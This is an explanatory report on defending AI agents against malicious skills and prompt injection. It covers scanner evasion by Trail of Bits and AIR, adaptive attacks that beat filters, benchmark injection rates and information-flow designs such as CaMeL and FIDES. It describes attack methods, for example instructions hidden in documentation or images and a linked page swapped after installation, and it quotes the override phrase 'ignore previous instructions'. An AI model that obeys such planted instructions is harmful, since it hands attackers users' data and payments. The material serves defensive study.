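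It is hard to tell unusual but legitimate code from malicious code without trusting what the skill's author wrote, according to *The sorry state of skill distribution* by Trail of Bits, a security research company. Its example is a script in Anthropic's official skills for Microsoft Office files that loads extra code into another program. Malware can use the same technique, but the script's comments explain that it works around a restriction in some sandboxes. Cisco's scanner rated it a low to medium risk.

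Rules usually miss an attack because they fail to find the malicious part, while language models often find it but classify it as harmless. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this second mistake caused between 64% and 90% of the misses, depending on the scanner. More than half of skill-vetter's 177 misses happened because it detected malicious instructions but treated them as harmless when the package contained no code to carry them out. This is a serious mistake because an agent can follow written instructions without any such code.

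A better prompt can correct some of these mistakes. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt and tested it on new skills, including 150 malicious and 150 benign ones from one benchmark. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9, and missed attacks fell from 11 to 6. Results improved in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. In the ninth, Qwen3.6 missed about 114 of 154 malicious skills even with the new prompt, slightly more than before. A scanner that does well on one collection of attacks may therefore do badly on another.

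### Skills designed to pass a scan

Most of these tests used skills that nobody had modified to evade the scanner. An attacker can download an open-source scanner, test a malicious skill against it and keep changing the skill until it passes.

Trail of Bits tried this in 2026. The researchers wrote four openly malicious skills, three of them in less than an hour altogether. They got past both scanners on ClawHub, Cisco's scanner, and the three scanners that skills.sh uses, from Gen, Socket and Snyk. Several different checks failed:

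- ClawHub's own model-based scanner read only part of a very long file.
- Cisco's scanner and those on skills.sh did not detect malicious compiled code that differed from the readable code beside it.
- The same scanners often missed instructions inside a document file.
- They also accepted a false business reason for a change that would have made the user's computer download software from an attacker.

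The last skill took a few hours because the researchers had to find wording that the models would accept. The scanners did not change between attempts, so the researchers could keep trying.

The limit on how much a scanner reads also affects skills that weren't designed to exploit it. Cisco's scanner with a language model found no sign of an attack in 66 cases. Yang and colleagues found that in 39 of them, the skill's main instructions exceeded a size limit, so the model never read them.

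Trail of Bits submitted changes that make Cisco's scanner analyse more programming languages and reject files it can't inspect. Rejecting those files would stop the attack through compiled code, but neither change affects the false business reason, which is ordinary text in an ordinary file. The experiment shows that a determined attacker can get past these scanners, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers do.

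Scanners can also miss malicious skills that were not optimised against them. *Surviving the Router* (2026) describes 24 malicious skills designed to make agents choose and run them. The harmful code was in a helper script that the main instructions used only indirectly. Cisco's and NVIDIA's rules missed all 24, and the best combination of scanner and language model missed 5.

*MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners on 36 skills with harmful instructions added to their teaching images. No scanner flagged more than 4 of the skills (11.1%). The scanners gave largely the same warnings about the original, clean versions, so even these few warnings were mostly unrelated to the added instructions. The scanners mainly inspect text and code, while many agents can also read images.

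DDIPE, an attack that hides harmful code in a skill's documentation examples, got past defences in 11.6% to 33.5% of tests, while explicit malicious instructions never got past strong defences. DDIPE's success rate is limited, but an attacker can publish many skills and needs only some of them to work.

### The brand-landingpage experiment

In June 2026, the security company AIR tested a skill whose files contained no malicious code. The skill, brand-landingpage, was advertised as interviewing users about their brand and building them a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool.

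To make the skill look trustworthy, AIR first submitted it to a GitHub repository that listed 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. The repository accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to have those stars too. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

In the attack The Hacker News describes, the skill told the agent to install Stitch's development kit by following the documentation at an outside address. AIR controlled that address, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. AIR ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those on skills.sh, and all of them marked it as safe.

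After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent had permission to do. AIR reported that about 26,000 agents ran the script, some of them on corporate accounts.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the experiment from traces left on GitHub. The skill was still publicly available in September. Its setup section instructed the agent to treat the outside documentation as the final authority, install whatever was missing and avoid bothering the user with technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author could write the same instructions for a new development kit. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which contained the product's name but did not belong to Google.

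The evidence for the different parts of AIR's account varies:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A popular skill repository accepted the skill | Hoppe found the file there |
| The skill contained no malicious code and sent agents to an outside page | Hoppe read the file |
| Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe | AIR's report; Trail of Bits had separately got other malicious skills past several of the same scanners |
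| AIR replaced the page after people had installed the skill | AIR's report |
| About 26,000 agents ran the script | AIR's report alone |

AIR sells a firewall that evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*), so, as with Plugin4Shell, it gains from making the problem sound serious. But the number of affected agents matters little for judging scanners, because the weakness would be the same if only 100 agents had run the script.

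Scanning the skill's files again or pinning their hashes would not have helped, because the files never changed. Even a scanner that followed the link during the review would have found Google's genuine documentation, though it might have flagged the link if it had compared the address with Google's own.

A registry could refuse every skill that tells agents to install software from an outside page. This would have stopped brand-landingpage, but it would also block many legitimate skills that need extra software. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, installation steps and outside code accounted for 9% of the findings behind false alarms. One scanner flagged the official installation command for a widely used developer tool because an attacker might later take over the website it downloads from. The brand-landingpage experiment shows that this concern is reasonable, but the same concern applies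 to much legitimate software.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when very few skills are malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among nearly 100,000. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, 157 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of benign ones. Both rates are assumptions, and the 2% is lower than most measured false-positive rates.

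The scanner catches 149 of the 157 malicious skills. It also flags 1,997 (2%) of the 99,843 benign skills. The registry therefore gets about 2,150 alarms, and only 7% of them are for malicious skills. The table repeats the calculation with rates that Yang and colleagues measured.

| Scanner | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
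| Assumed scanner (catches 95%, wrongly flags 2%) | 149 | 1,997 | 7% | 8 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 (93.0%, 6.3%) | 146 | 6,290 | 2.3% | 11 |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 (95.1%, 17.8%) | 149 | 17,772 | 0.8% | 8 |

The number of malicious skills is uncertain. When Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills, they classified only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign and the rest risky or suspicious without clear evidence of intent. If 95 is correct, only about 4% of the assumed scanner's alarms would be real.

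False alarm rates can also be very different in real registries than in tests. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on more than 84,000 ClawHub skills and found that the scanner recommended against installing 45.8% of them. Many users probably learn to ignore advice that rules out nearly half the registry.

MALSKILLS raised far fewer false alarms in real registries than its own test would suggest. Reviewers did not confirm 220 of the 620 skills it flagged there, or about 0.15% of all the skills it scanned. At the test's 5% false alarm rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 7,500. This may be because the popular skills in the test used more sensitive operations than ordinary skills do. MALSKILLS may also have missed more malicious skills in the registries than in the test, but nobody has reviewed the 149,488 skills it passed.

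Using several scanners doesn't easily solve the problem, because they often disagree. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags. A registry that acted only when all seven agreed would ignore almost every flag, while one that acted on any flag would have too many to review. Scanners may disagree partly because they look for different things. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), for example, leaves Snyk's scanner out of its comparison because that scanner focuses on prompt injection and vulnerabilities rather than malicious skills in general.

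Some scanners have a middle category for uncertain cases. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET labelled about 25,000 skills suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious. This prioritizes the clearest cases, but someone still has to decide what to do with the suspicious ones.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a registry than for the invoice assistant's company. If each review took 15 minutes, the registry in the example would need nearly 540 hours to check its alarms. The company needs only one formatting skill. If that skill is benign, the assumed scanner has a 2% chance of flagging it, in which case the company can ask an expert to read it or choose another.

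In this example, a clean result also lowers the chance that a skill is malicious, from about 1 in 640 before the scan to about 1 in 12,000 after it. But this calculation assumes that the scanner catches 95% of the attacks people actually use, which would no longer be true if attackers tested their skills against it first.

### Is an imperfect scanner worth using?

Companies that make scanners argue that registries need scanners because people can't read every new skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose company Snyk sells a scanner, write that "automated security analysis is no longer optional". VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reports in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days early that year.

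Some of these attacks were crude. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single ClawHub account published more than 300 infected skills. ClawHub then began sending every new skill to VirusTotal. ClawHub approves skills that appear harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, called this "one layer" of security.

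Cost is an argument for scanning. At the prices Yang and colleagues report, checking 100,000 skills with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6 would cost about $116. With GPT-5.4 it would cost about $50,000, which a large registry could still afford. Human review at 15 minutes per skill would take 25,000 hours.

The detection figures also support scanning skills before installation, provided that the scanner uses a good language model. Scanners that used only rules caught between 7.4% and 85.1% of malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' tests, and the one that caught 85.1% wrongly flagged half of the benign skills. Even with a language model, scanners sometimes passed crude attacks. For example, DeepSeek-V4 read a skill that told users to copy a script from an outside website and run it, classified this as an ordinary installation step, and reported no threat.

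Malicious skills also remain in registries that already use scanners. Wang and colleagues found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that say they run security checks. The checks therefore miss some attacks, but the share they stop is unknown because nobody knows how many malicious skills the registries had already blocked.

Trail of Bits accepts that better scanners will help a little, but advises against using public skill marketplaces for any agent that handles sensitive work. It recommends a small collection of skills that people have reviewed, with fixed versions and control over who may add or update them. The two positions are compatible if a company uses a scanner only to reject skills. Treating a clean result as approval is dangerous because the clerk may then install a skill that anyone who read it would have rejected.

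For the invoice assistant, the company could scan each formatting skill several times and set aside any that the scanner flags or that contain files it can't inspect. Someone who can read code should then review the best remaining candidate, including every address it mentions. Formatting payment records doesn't require an internet connection or extra software, so the company can refuse any skill that asks for either.

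## Can filters catch malicious instructions in what an agent reads?

A company can scan and pin the formatting skill before anyone uses it, but new emails and PDFs reach the invoice assistant every day, so a filter has to classify unreviewed text within seconds. Ordinary input checks keep instructions out of simple fields such as a currency code. Filters for free text stop most known attacks, especially when they use one of the best current models. But attackers who adapt to a filter usually get past it, and even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high risk over many attempts.

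### Checking the form of the data

Programmers have long protected software by checking the form of its input. A schema is a written list of the fields a message may contain, with the type and length of each and sometimes the allowed values. A program rejects any message that doesn't fit. For the form that the invoice assistant fills in before a payment, the schema might have these rules:

| Field | Rule | What could still be wrong |
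|---|---|---|
| Currency | One of the five codes the company uses | The supplier bills in a different currency on the list |
| Amount | A positive number with two decimals, up to 20,000 | The amount is too high |
| Due date | A real date within the next year | The date is too early |
| Account number | Correct length and check digits | The account belongs to a thief |
| Note | Up to 500 characters | Anything that fits in 500 characters |

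The first four fields can't carry an instruction, because none of them can hold a sentence. The note is checked only for length, so a harmless request to quote the order number would pass, and so would an instruction to forward last month's invoices to a stranger.

Schemas can also restrict requests that leave the company. The currency tool needs only an amount and two currency codes. If the schema allows no other field, a poisoned tool description can't make the assistant send a supplier's bank details, apart from the few digits that might fit into the amount. The company should keep this schema on its own gateway, because the tool's operator could add a field to its own version.

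However, a supplier's PDF isn't divided into separate fields, so the model has to read the whole page, including any instructions on it, to fill in the form. It could then do something else, such as send an email, and the check on the form wouldn't prevent that. Structured electronic invoices avoid this problem because an ordinary program can copy the amount and date, so the model doesn't need to read the note.

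### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database interprets the command before it receives the visitor's text, so the text cannot change the command.

A language model reads the company's instructions and the supplier's note in a single step, which makes them hard to separate. The task adds to the difficulty because the assistant has to interpret the note to learn that payment is due in 14 days, whereas a database can store a name without interpreting it. When the model interprets the note, it can also take an instruction from it.

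David C lists the main defences researchers are working on: detecting injections, marking data as data rather than instructions, and training models to prioritise real instructions. The post warns companies to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests that language models may be a bad fit for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has also said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

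David C expects prompt injection to follow the same course as SQL injection if developers ignore the problem. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of data leaks before better defaults made them rare. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent prompt injection.

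### The filters in use

The simplest filter removes text that a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white page or invisible characters. A company can turn each PDF into an image and read the text back from it, so that the model gets roughly what an accounts clerk would see. This works well against a sentence hidden in a CV, but it doesn't remove visible instructions, including those in the small print of an invoice, which few clerks read.

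Another simple filter blocks known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on this, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

Developers can also use spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Both take little work and need no change to the model, but neither forces it to ignore malicious instructions.

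A classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that labels a passage as safe or as an injection before the main model reads it. Developers train it on ordinary text and known attacks. Invoices are hard to classify because every invoice asks the reader to send money to a certain account by a certain date. A classifier that flags every request would block every invoice, while a more lenient one may let through a polite request to pay a different account.

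Model developers also train the main model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first and the user's second, while text from documents and tools should have no authority. In training, the model gets tasks in which a document contains a conflicting instruction, and it earns a reward for ignoring that instruction and finishing the user's task. The ranking helps only if the model identifies the source correctly, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its tag. The ranking also doesn't help against a forged invoice, because a false account number doesn't conflict with the clerk's instructions.

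These filters have to cover every route into the context window. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, so filtering only the emails would leave the currency tool's answers unchecked. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that filtering input and output suits a model that reads one message and gives one answer. An agent, however, can save something to memory and act on it weeks later, and the harm may come from a combination of actions that are each permitted.

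### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a filter on a fixed collection of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this is misleading because a real attacker who fails will change the attack. The researchers, several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how well 12 published defences held up against attackers who adapted. Two of the 12 dealt only with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules.

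In their automated attacks, a program proposed an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding, and used the result to write the next one. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. Against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95%. Against a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office policy, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

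On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test can never prove it secure. They still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, since these filters are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

The attackers had the advantage of plenty of computing power and a search program that received each classifier's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who sends a forged invoice usually sees only whether the money arrives. But an attacker can often download or rent the same classifier and practise in private, as Trail of Bits did with the scanners for skills.

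The models in the study are also more than a year old, and developers have since changed how they train them. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, but training that kept searching for new attacks gave real protection. OpenAI now does something similar for prompt injection, training its internal attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a set of defending models, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their tasks.

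GPT-Red broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not seen in training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol partly on GPT-Red's attacks, and this model failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are malicious instructions in the prompt itself. This is a large improvement, but the test used the same attacker that helped train the model, and a different attacker may find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

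### Injection rates in 2026

Most companies can't run such tests and depend on published figures. Model developers publish some in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a comparison on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the benchmark used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, in which agents wrote code, called tools or operated a screen.

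Gray Swan published its own results in December, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises them. *FrontierBreach*, from another security company, PromptArmor, plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports a setting of k=5, which usually means five tries at each task.

| Test | Attempts | Lowest success rates | Some other models |
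|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark in Anthropic's system card, July 2026 | 15 | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Claude Mythos 5 2.6%, Claude Fable 5 2.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's own results, December 2026 | 15 | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| PromptArmor, November 2026 | k=5 | Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra 7.6% | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 10.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 33.3%, Grok 4.5 91.4% |

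The choice of model clearly matters. Moving the invoice assistant from one of the weakest models to one of the strongest would probably protect a company more than any separate filter could. The exact ranking of the models is less certain. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases in one test and 10.0% in another, and PromptArmor's margins of error are wide enough that its two best models may be equally good.

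The testers also have their own interests. Gray Swan (2026) funds its public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it tests models privately for AI labs. PromptArmor built its attacks from its own research and advertises how often they succeed.

According to OpenAI's latest figures, reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, the model was 99.99% robust to direct injections but only 97.13% robust to indirect ones. The second figure is the important one for the invoice assistant, because strangers write to it through emails and PDFs.

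A single model's results also vary with the task. According to figures from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which VentureBeat reported in February, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced this to 57.1%. A company should therefore look for a test that resembles its own use. A good result in coding is little evidence that an assistant can safely read invoices and send payments.

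Safeguards around the model did better with Claude Opus 5. Attacks through a web browser succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone, but in none of 129 scenarios with Anthropic's Auto Mode. Auto Mode scans what the model reads and separately reviews risky actions before they run. The Decoder notes that an attacker has to get past both checks. Only the scan is an input filter, and the result doesn't show how much each check contributed.

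If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), or 2.3% for 129 scenarios. That bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Auto Mode in Claude Code and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a different kind of attack specifically for that system, and it worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. His attack didn't tell the model to do anything harmful, so a filter had no malicious instruction to find.

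Published rates may also miss attacks that take effect later. In Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026, none of the benchmarks tested attacks that unfold over several sessions. MemoryDojo has since tested them.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

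Attacks on the best current models succeed less than 1% of the time. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. If the invoice assistant used that model and received one attack as good as those in the benchmark every working day, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one success in a year of 250 working days. Most companies wouldn't face such good attacks every day, but a single success could cost the full invoice amount.

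The formula can be checked against tests with results for both single and repeated attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
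| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the predictions, and the gap is largest after many attempts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. Its average rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100, because repeating an attack that can't succeed doesn't help. Real tests fall between this extreme and the formula. Whenever the rate varies between scenarios, putting the average into the formula gives too high a result.

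Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a November 2026 contest, not limited to hidden instructions, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break various models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, anyone who made 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. People made more than 1,200 attempts on average, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill probably explains much of the difference.

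Repeated attacks can also succeed more often than they would if each attempt were independent, because attackers learn from their failures. Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that in the longer conversations the success rate rose about ninefold against GPT-5.4, to nearly 25%, and from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. It fell against Amazon's three Nova models. The attackers in these tests typed directly to the model and saw its answers. An attacker who emails invoices gets less feedback, unless the assistant replies.

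The company can limit the number of attempts. David C recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. If the company blocks a sender after two suspicious invoices, that sender can't make 100 attempts, though the attacker can easily start again from a new email address.

An attacker can also send one email to many companies. If such emails work 0.2% of the time, sending one to 10,000 companies hijacks 20 assistants on average. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the number hijacked can then vary much more from one email to the next. Companies that use the same model and filter share weaknesses, so most such emails might hijack no assistants, and an occasional one might hijack thousands.

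## How can an agent keep track of which data to trust?

In information-flow control, a program outside the model labels each piece of data by source and secrecy, carries the labels through every step, and blocks actions that aren't allowed for data with those labels. For example, it could let a supplier's email set the amount of an invoice but not the account that receives the money, however genuine the email looked. The program doesn't have to recognise malicious text, as a filter does, and an attacker with enough attempts can often find wording that gets past a filter.

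In published tests, these systems have stopped almost all the attacks that their rules cover. They also stop agents from finishing some ordinary tasks, and they rely on correct labels and on tools that behave as described.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

The method is older than language models. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it to agents at Microsoft. Each piece of data has two labels:

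- **Integrity** is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The clerk's request is T, and a supplier's PDF is U.
- **Secrecy** is the set of people who may read the data.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label. If the symbol ⊔ means "combined with", the rules for integrity are:

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

For secrecy, only people who are allowed to read both sources may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya's email contains early sales figures, and Marco's asks about those figures, which he isn't allowed to see yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without approval. The label prevents an ordinary mistake here, since nobody is attacking the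 agent.

Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with the tool's policy. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, two policies are enough for most practical cases. Writing ℓ(x) for the integrity label of x, they are:

1. **Trusted action:** allow the call only if ℓ(decision) = T, and ℓ(argument) = T for every argument that has to be trusted.
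2. **Permitted flow:** allow a call that sends data *d* to recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*), meaning that every recipient may read the data.

The second policy limits what a message can reveal, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection on its own, because an injected instruction could still make the agent send a message.

The output of a language model is hard to label because the model reads its whole context window at once, and nobody can reliably say which passages influenced a decision. It is safest to assume that the decision has the combined label of everything in the window. Once the invoice assistant has read one supplier's email, every later decision in that session is U, and the assistant can't pay anyone. When Costa and colleagues tested a plain agent in a simulated bank, enforcing the policies cut the share of tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%.

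Some researchers try to estimate which passages influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds those messages and then generates the answer again from them alone. RTBAS, one of the systems in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), can use another language model to judge what influenced a result. Relying on a model's judgment brings back some of the uncertainty that labels are supposed to remove. The better-known designs keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

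### Two models instead of one

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A planning model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The planner refers to the text by a variable name, so it can pass the text along without reading it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of some meeting notes sent to a colleague. The planner can decide on both steps without seeing the notes. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the program around the models sends it. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything.

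The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. Suppose the colleague's address is also in the notes, and the quarantined model has to find it. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the model return the attacker's address instead. The summary then goes to the attacker, even though the planner's steps are correct.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adds labels to the dual-model pattern. The resulting system, CaMeL, has three main parts, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

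Before the agent reads any untrusted data, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program one line at a time and is the only part of the system that calls tools. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, such as an address, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores its answer in a variable.

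The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small Python function that takes the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. An injected instruction can change a variable's value and may affect which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a step to the plan.

CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval step, CaMeL may not detect this until the last step, after all the earlier ones have run. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a simplified model of every path it could take and checks those paths against the rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives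 a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. Because the simplified model handles loops conservatively, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, decides on one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan first. Whenever a tool returns data, the program around the model compares the data's label with the label of the context window. If adding the data would make the window's label more restrictive, the program stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still see the rest, so in a list of emails it might see the dates but not the subject lines.

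The planner can pass a variable to a tool, ask the quarantined model a question about it, or read its contents directly. Reading an untrusted variable makes the whole context window untrusted, which blocks important actions from then on.

Many tasks depend on what a document says, so FIDES also allows very limited answers. In one example, a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no, and the label records that restriction. A policy can then let the planner read the answer, because a yes or no can't contain an instruction. A choice from a fixed list can carry more information, and free text can carry any amount.

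An attacker still controls that one answer and could use it to put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, but can't replace the calendar event with a different action.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the invoice assistant receives an email that seems to be from a printing firm the company uses. The attached PDF looks like a normal invoice for $4,000, but the bank account belongs to a thief. A filter that looks for injected instructions won't catch the PDF because it contains none.

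The clerk types, "Pay the printing firm's invoice that came this morning." The company's policy for the payment tool is:

allow pay(account, amount) only if ℓ(decision) = T and ℓ(account) = T

In a system like FIDES, the task would go as follows:

| Step | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk's request enters the planner's context window | T |
| 2 | The planner calls the email tool, and the program stores the email and PDF in variables | U for the variables; the context window stays T |
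| 3 | The quarantined model reads the PDF and extracts the amount and account number into new variables | U ⊔ T = U for both |
| 4 | The planner sends the amount to the currency tool, which returns a sum in euros | U ⊔ T = U, even if the company trusts the tool |
| 5 | The planner asks to pay that sum into the extracted account | Decision T, account U, amount U |
| 6 | The program compares these labels with the policy | ℓ(account) is not T, so it blocks the payment |

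In step 3, the question to the quarantined model is labeled T and the PDF is labeled U, so the answer is labeled U. The account number keeps that label until the payment call. The program never examines the number itself, so it would also block a genuine invoice.

The company therefore needs another source for account numbers. It could keep a register of suppliers that only the clerk can change, and label its contents T. The planner would take the account number from the register, the policy would allow the payment, and the thief would receive nothing. When a supplier does change banks, the clerk would call the supplier and update the register.

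The assistant's memory can serve as a record of which data to trust only if its notes keep their labels. In Costa and colleagues' formal model, notes keep their labels because anything a tool writes to storage takes the combined label of the call and the data.

The amount is a harder problem. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules blocks any money transfer if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This rule would block every payment by the invoice assistant, since the amount always comes from the supplier. The policy above accepts an untrusted amount, so a forged invoice could still make the company overpay the real printing firm. Comparing the amount with the original order, which the company wrote itself, would catch the overcharge.

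### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. Costa and colleagues paired each task with all the attacks for its environment and used GPT-4o as the model. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

| System | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
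|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables prevented most of the attacks, but only the policies stopped all of them. The attack counts exclude cases the team judged not to be real successes, such as messages the policy allowed. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policies.

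The team labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The zero is therefore good evidence that FIDES enforces its labels correctly, but it is little evidence of whether a company would choose the right labels, because a company doesn't have a list of the places where attackers will put their text.

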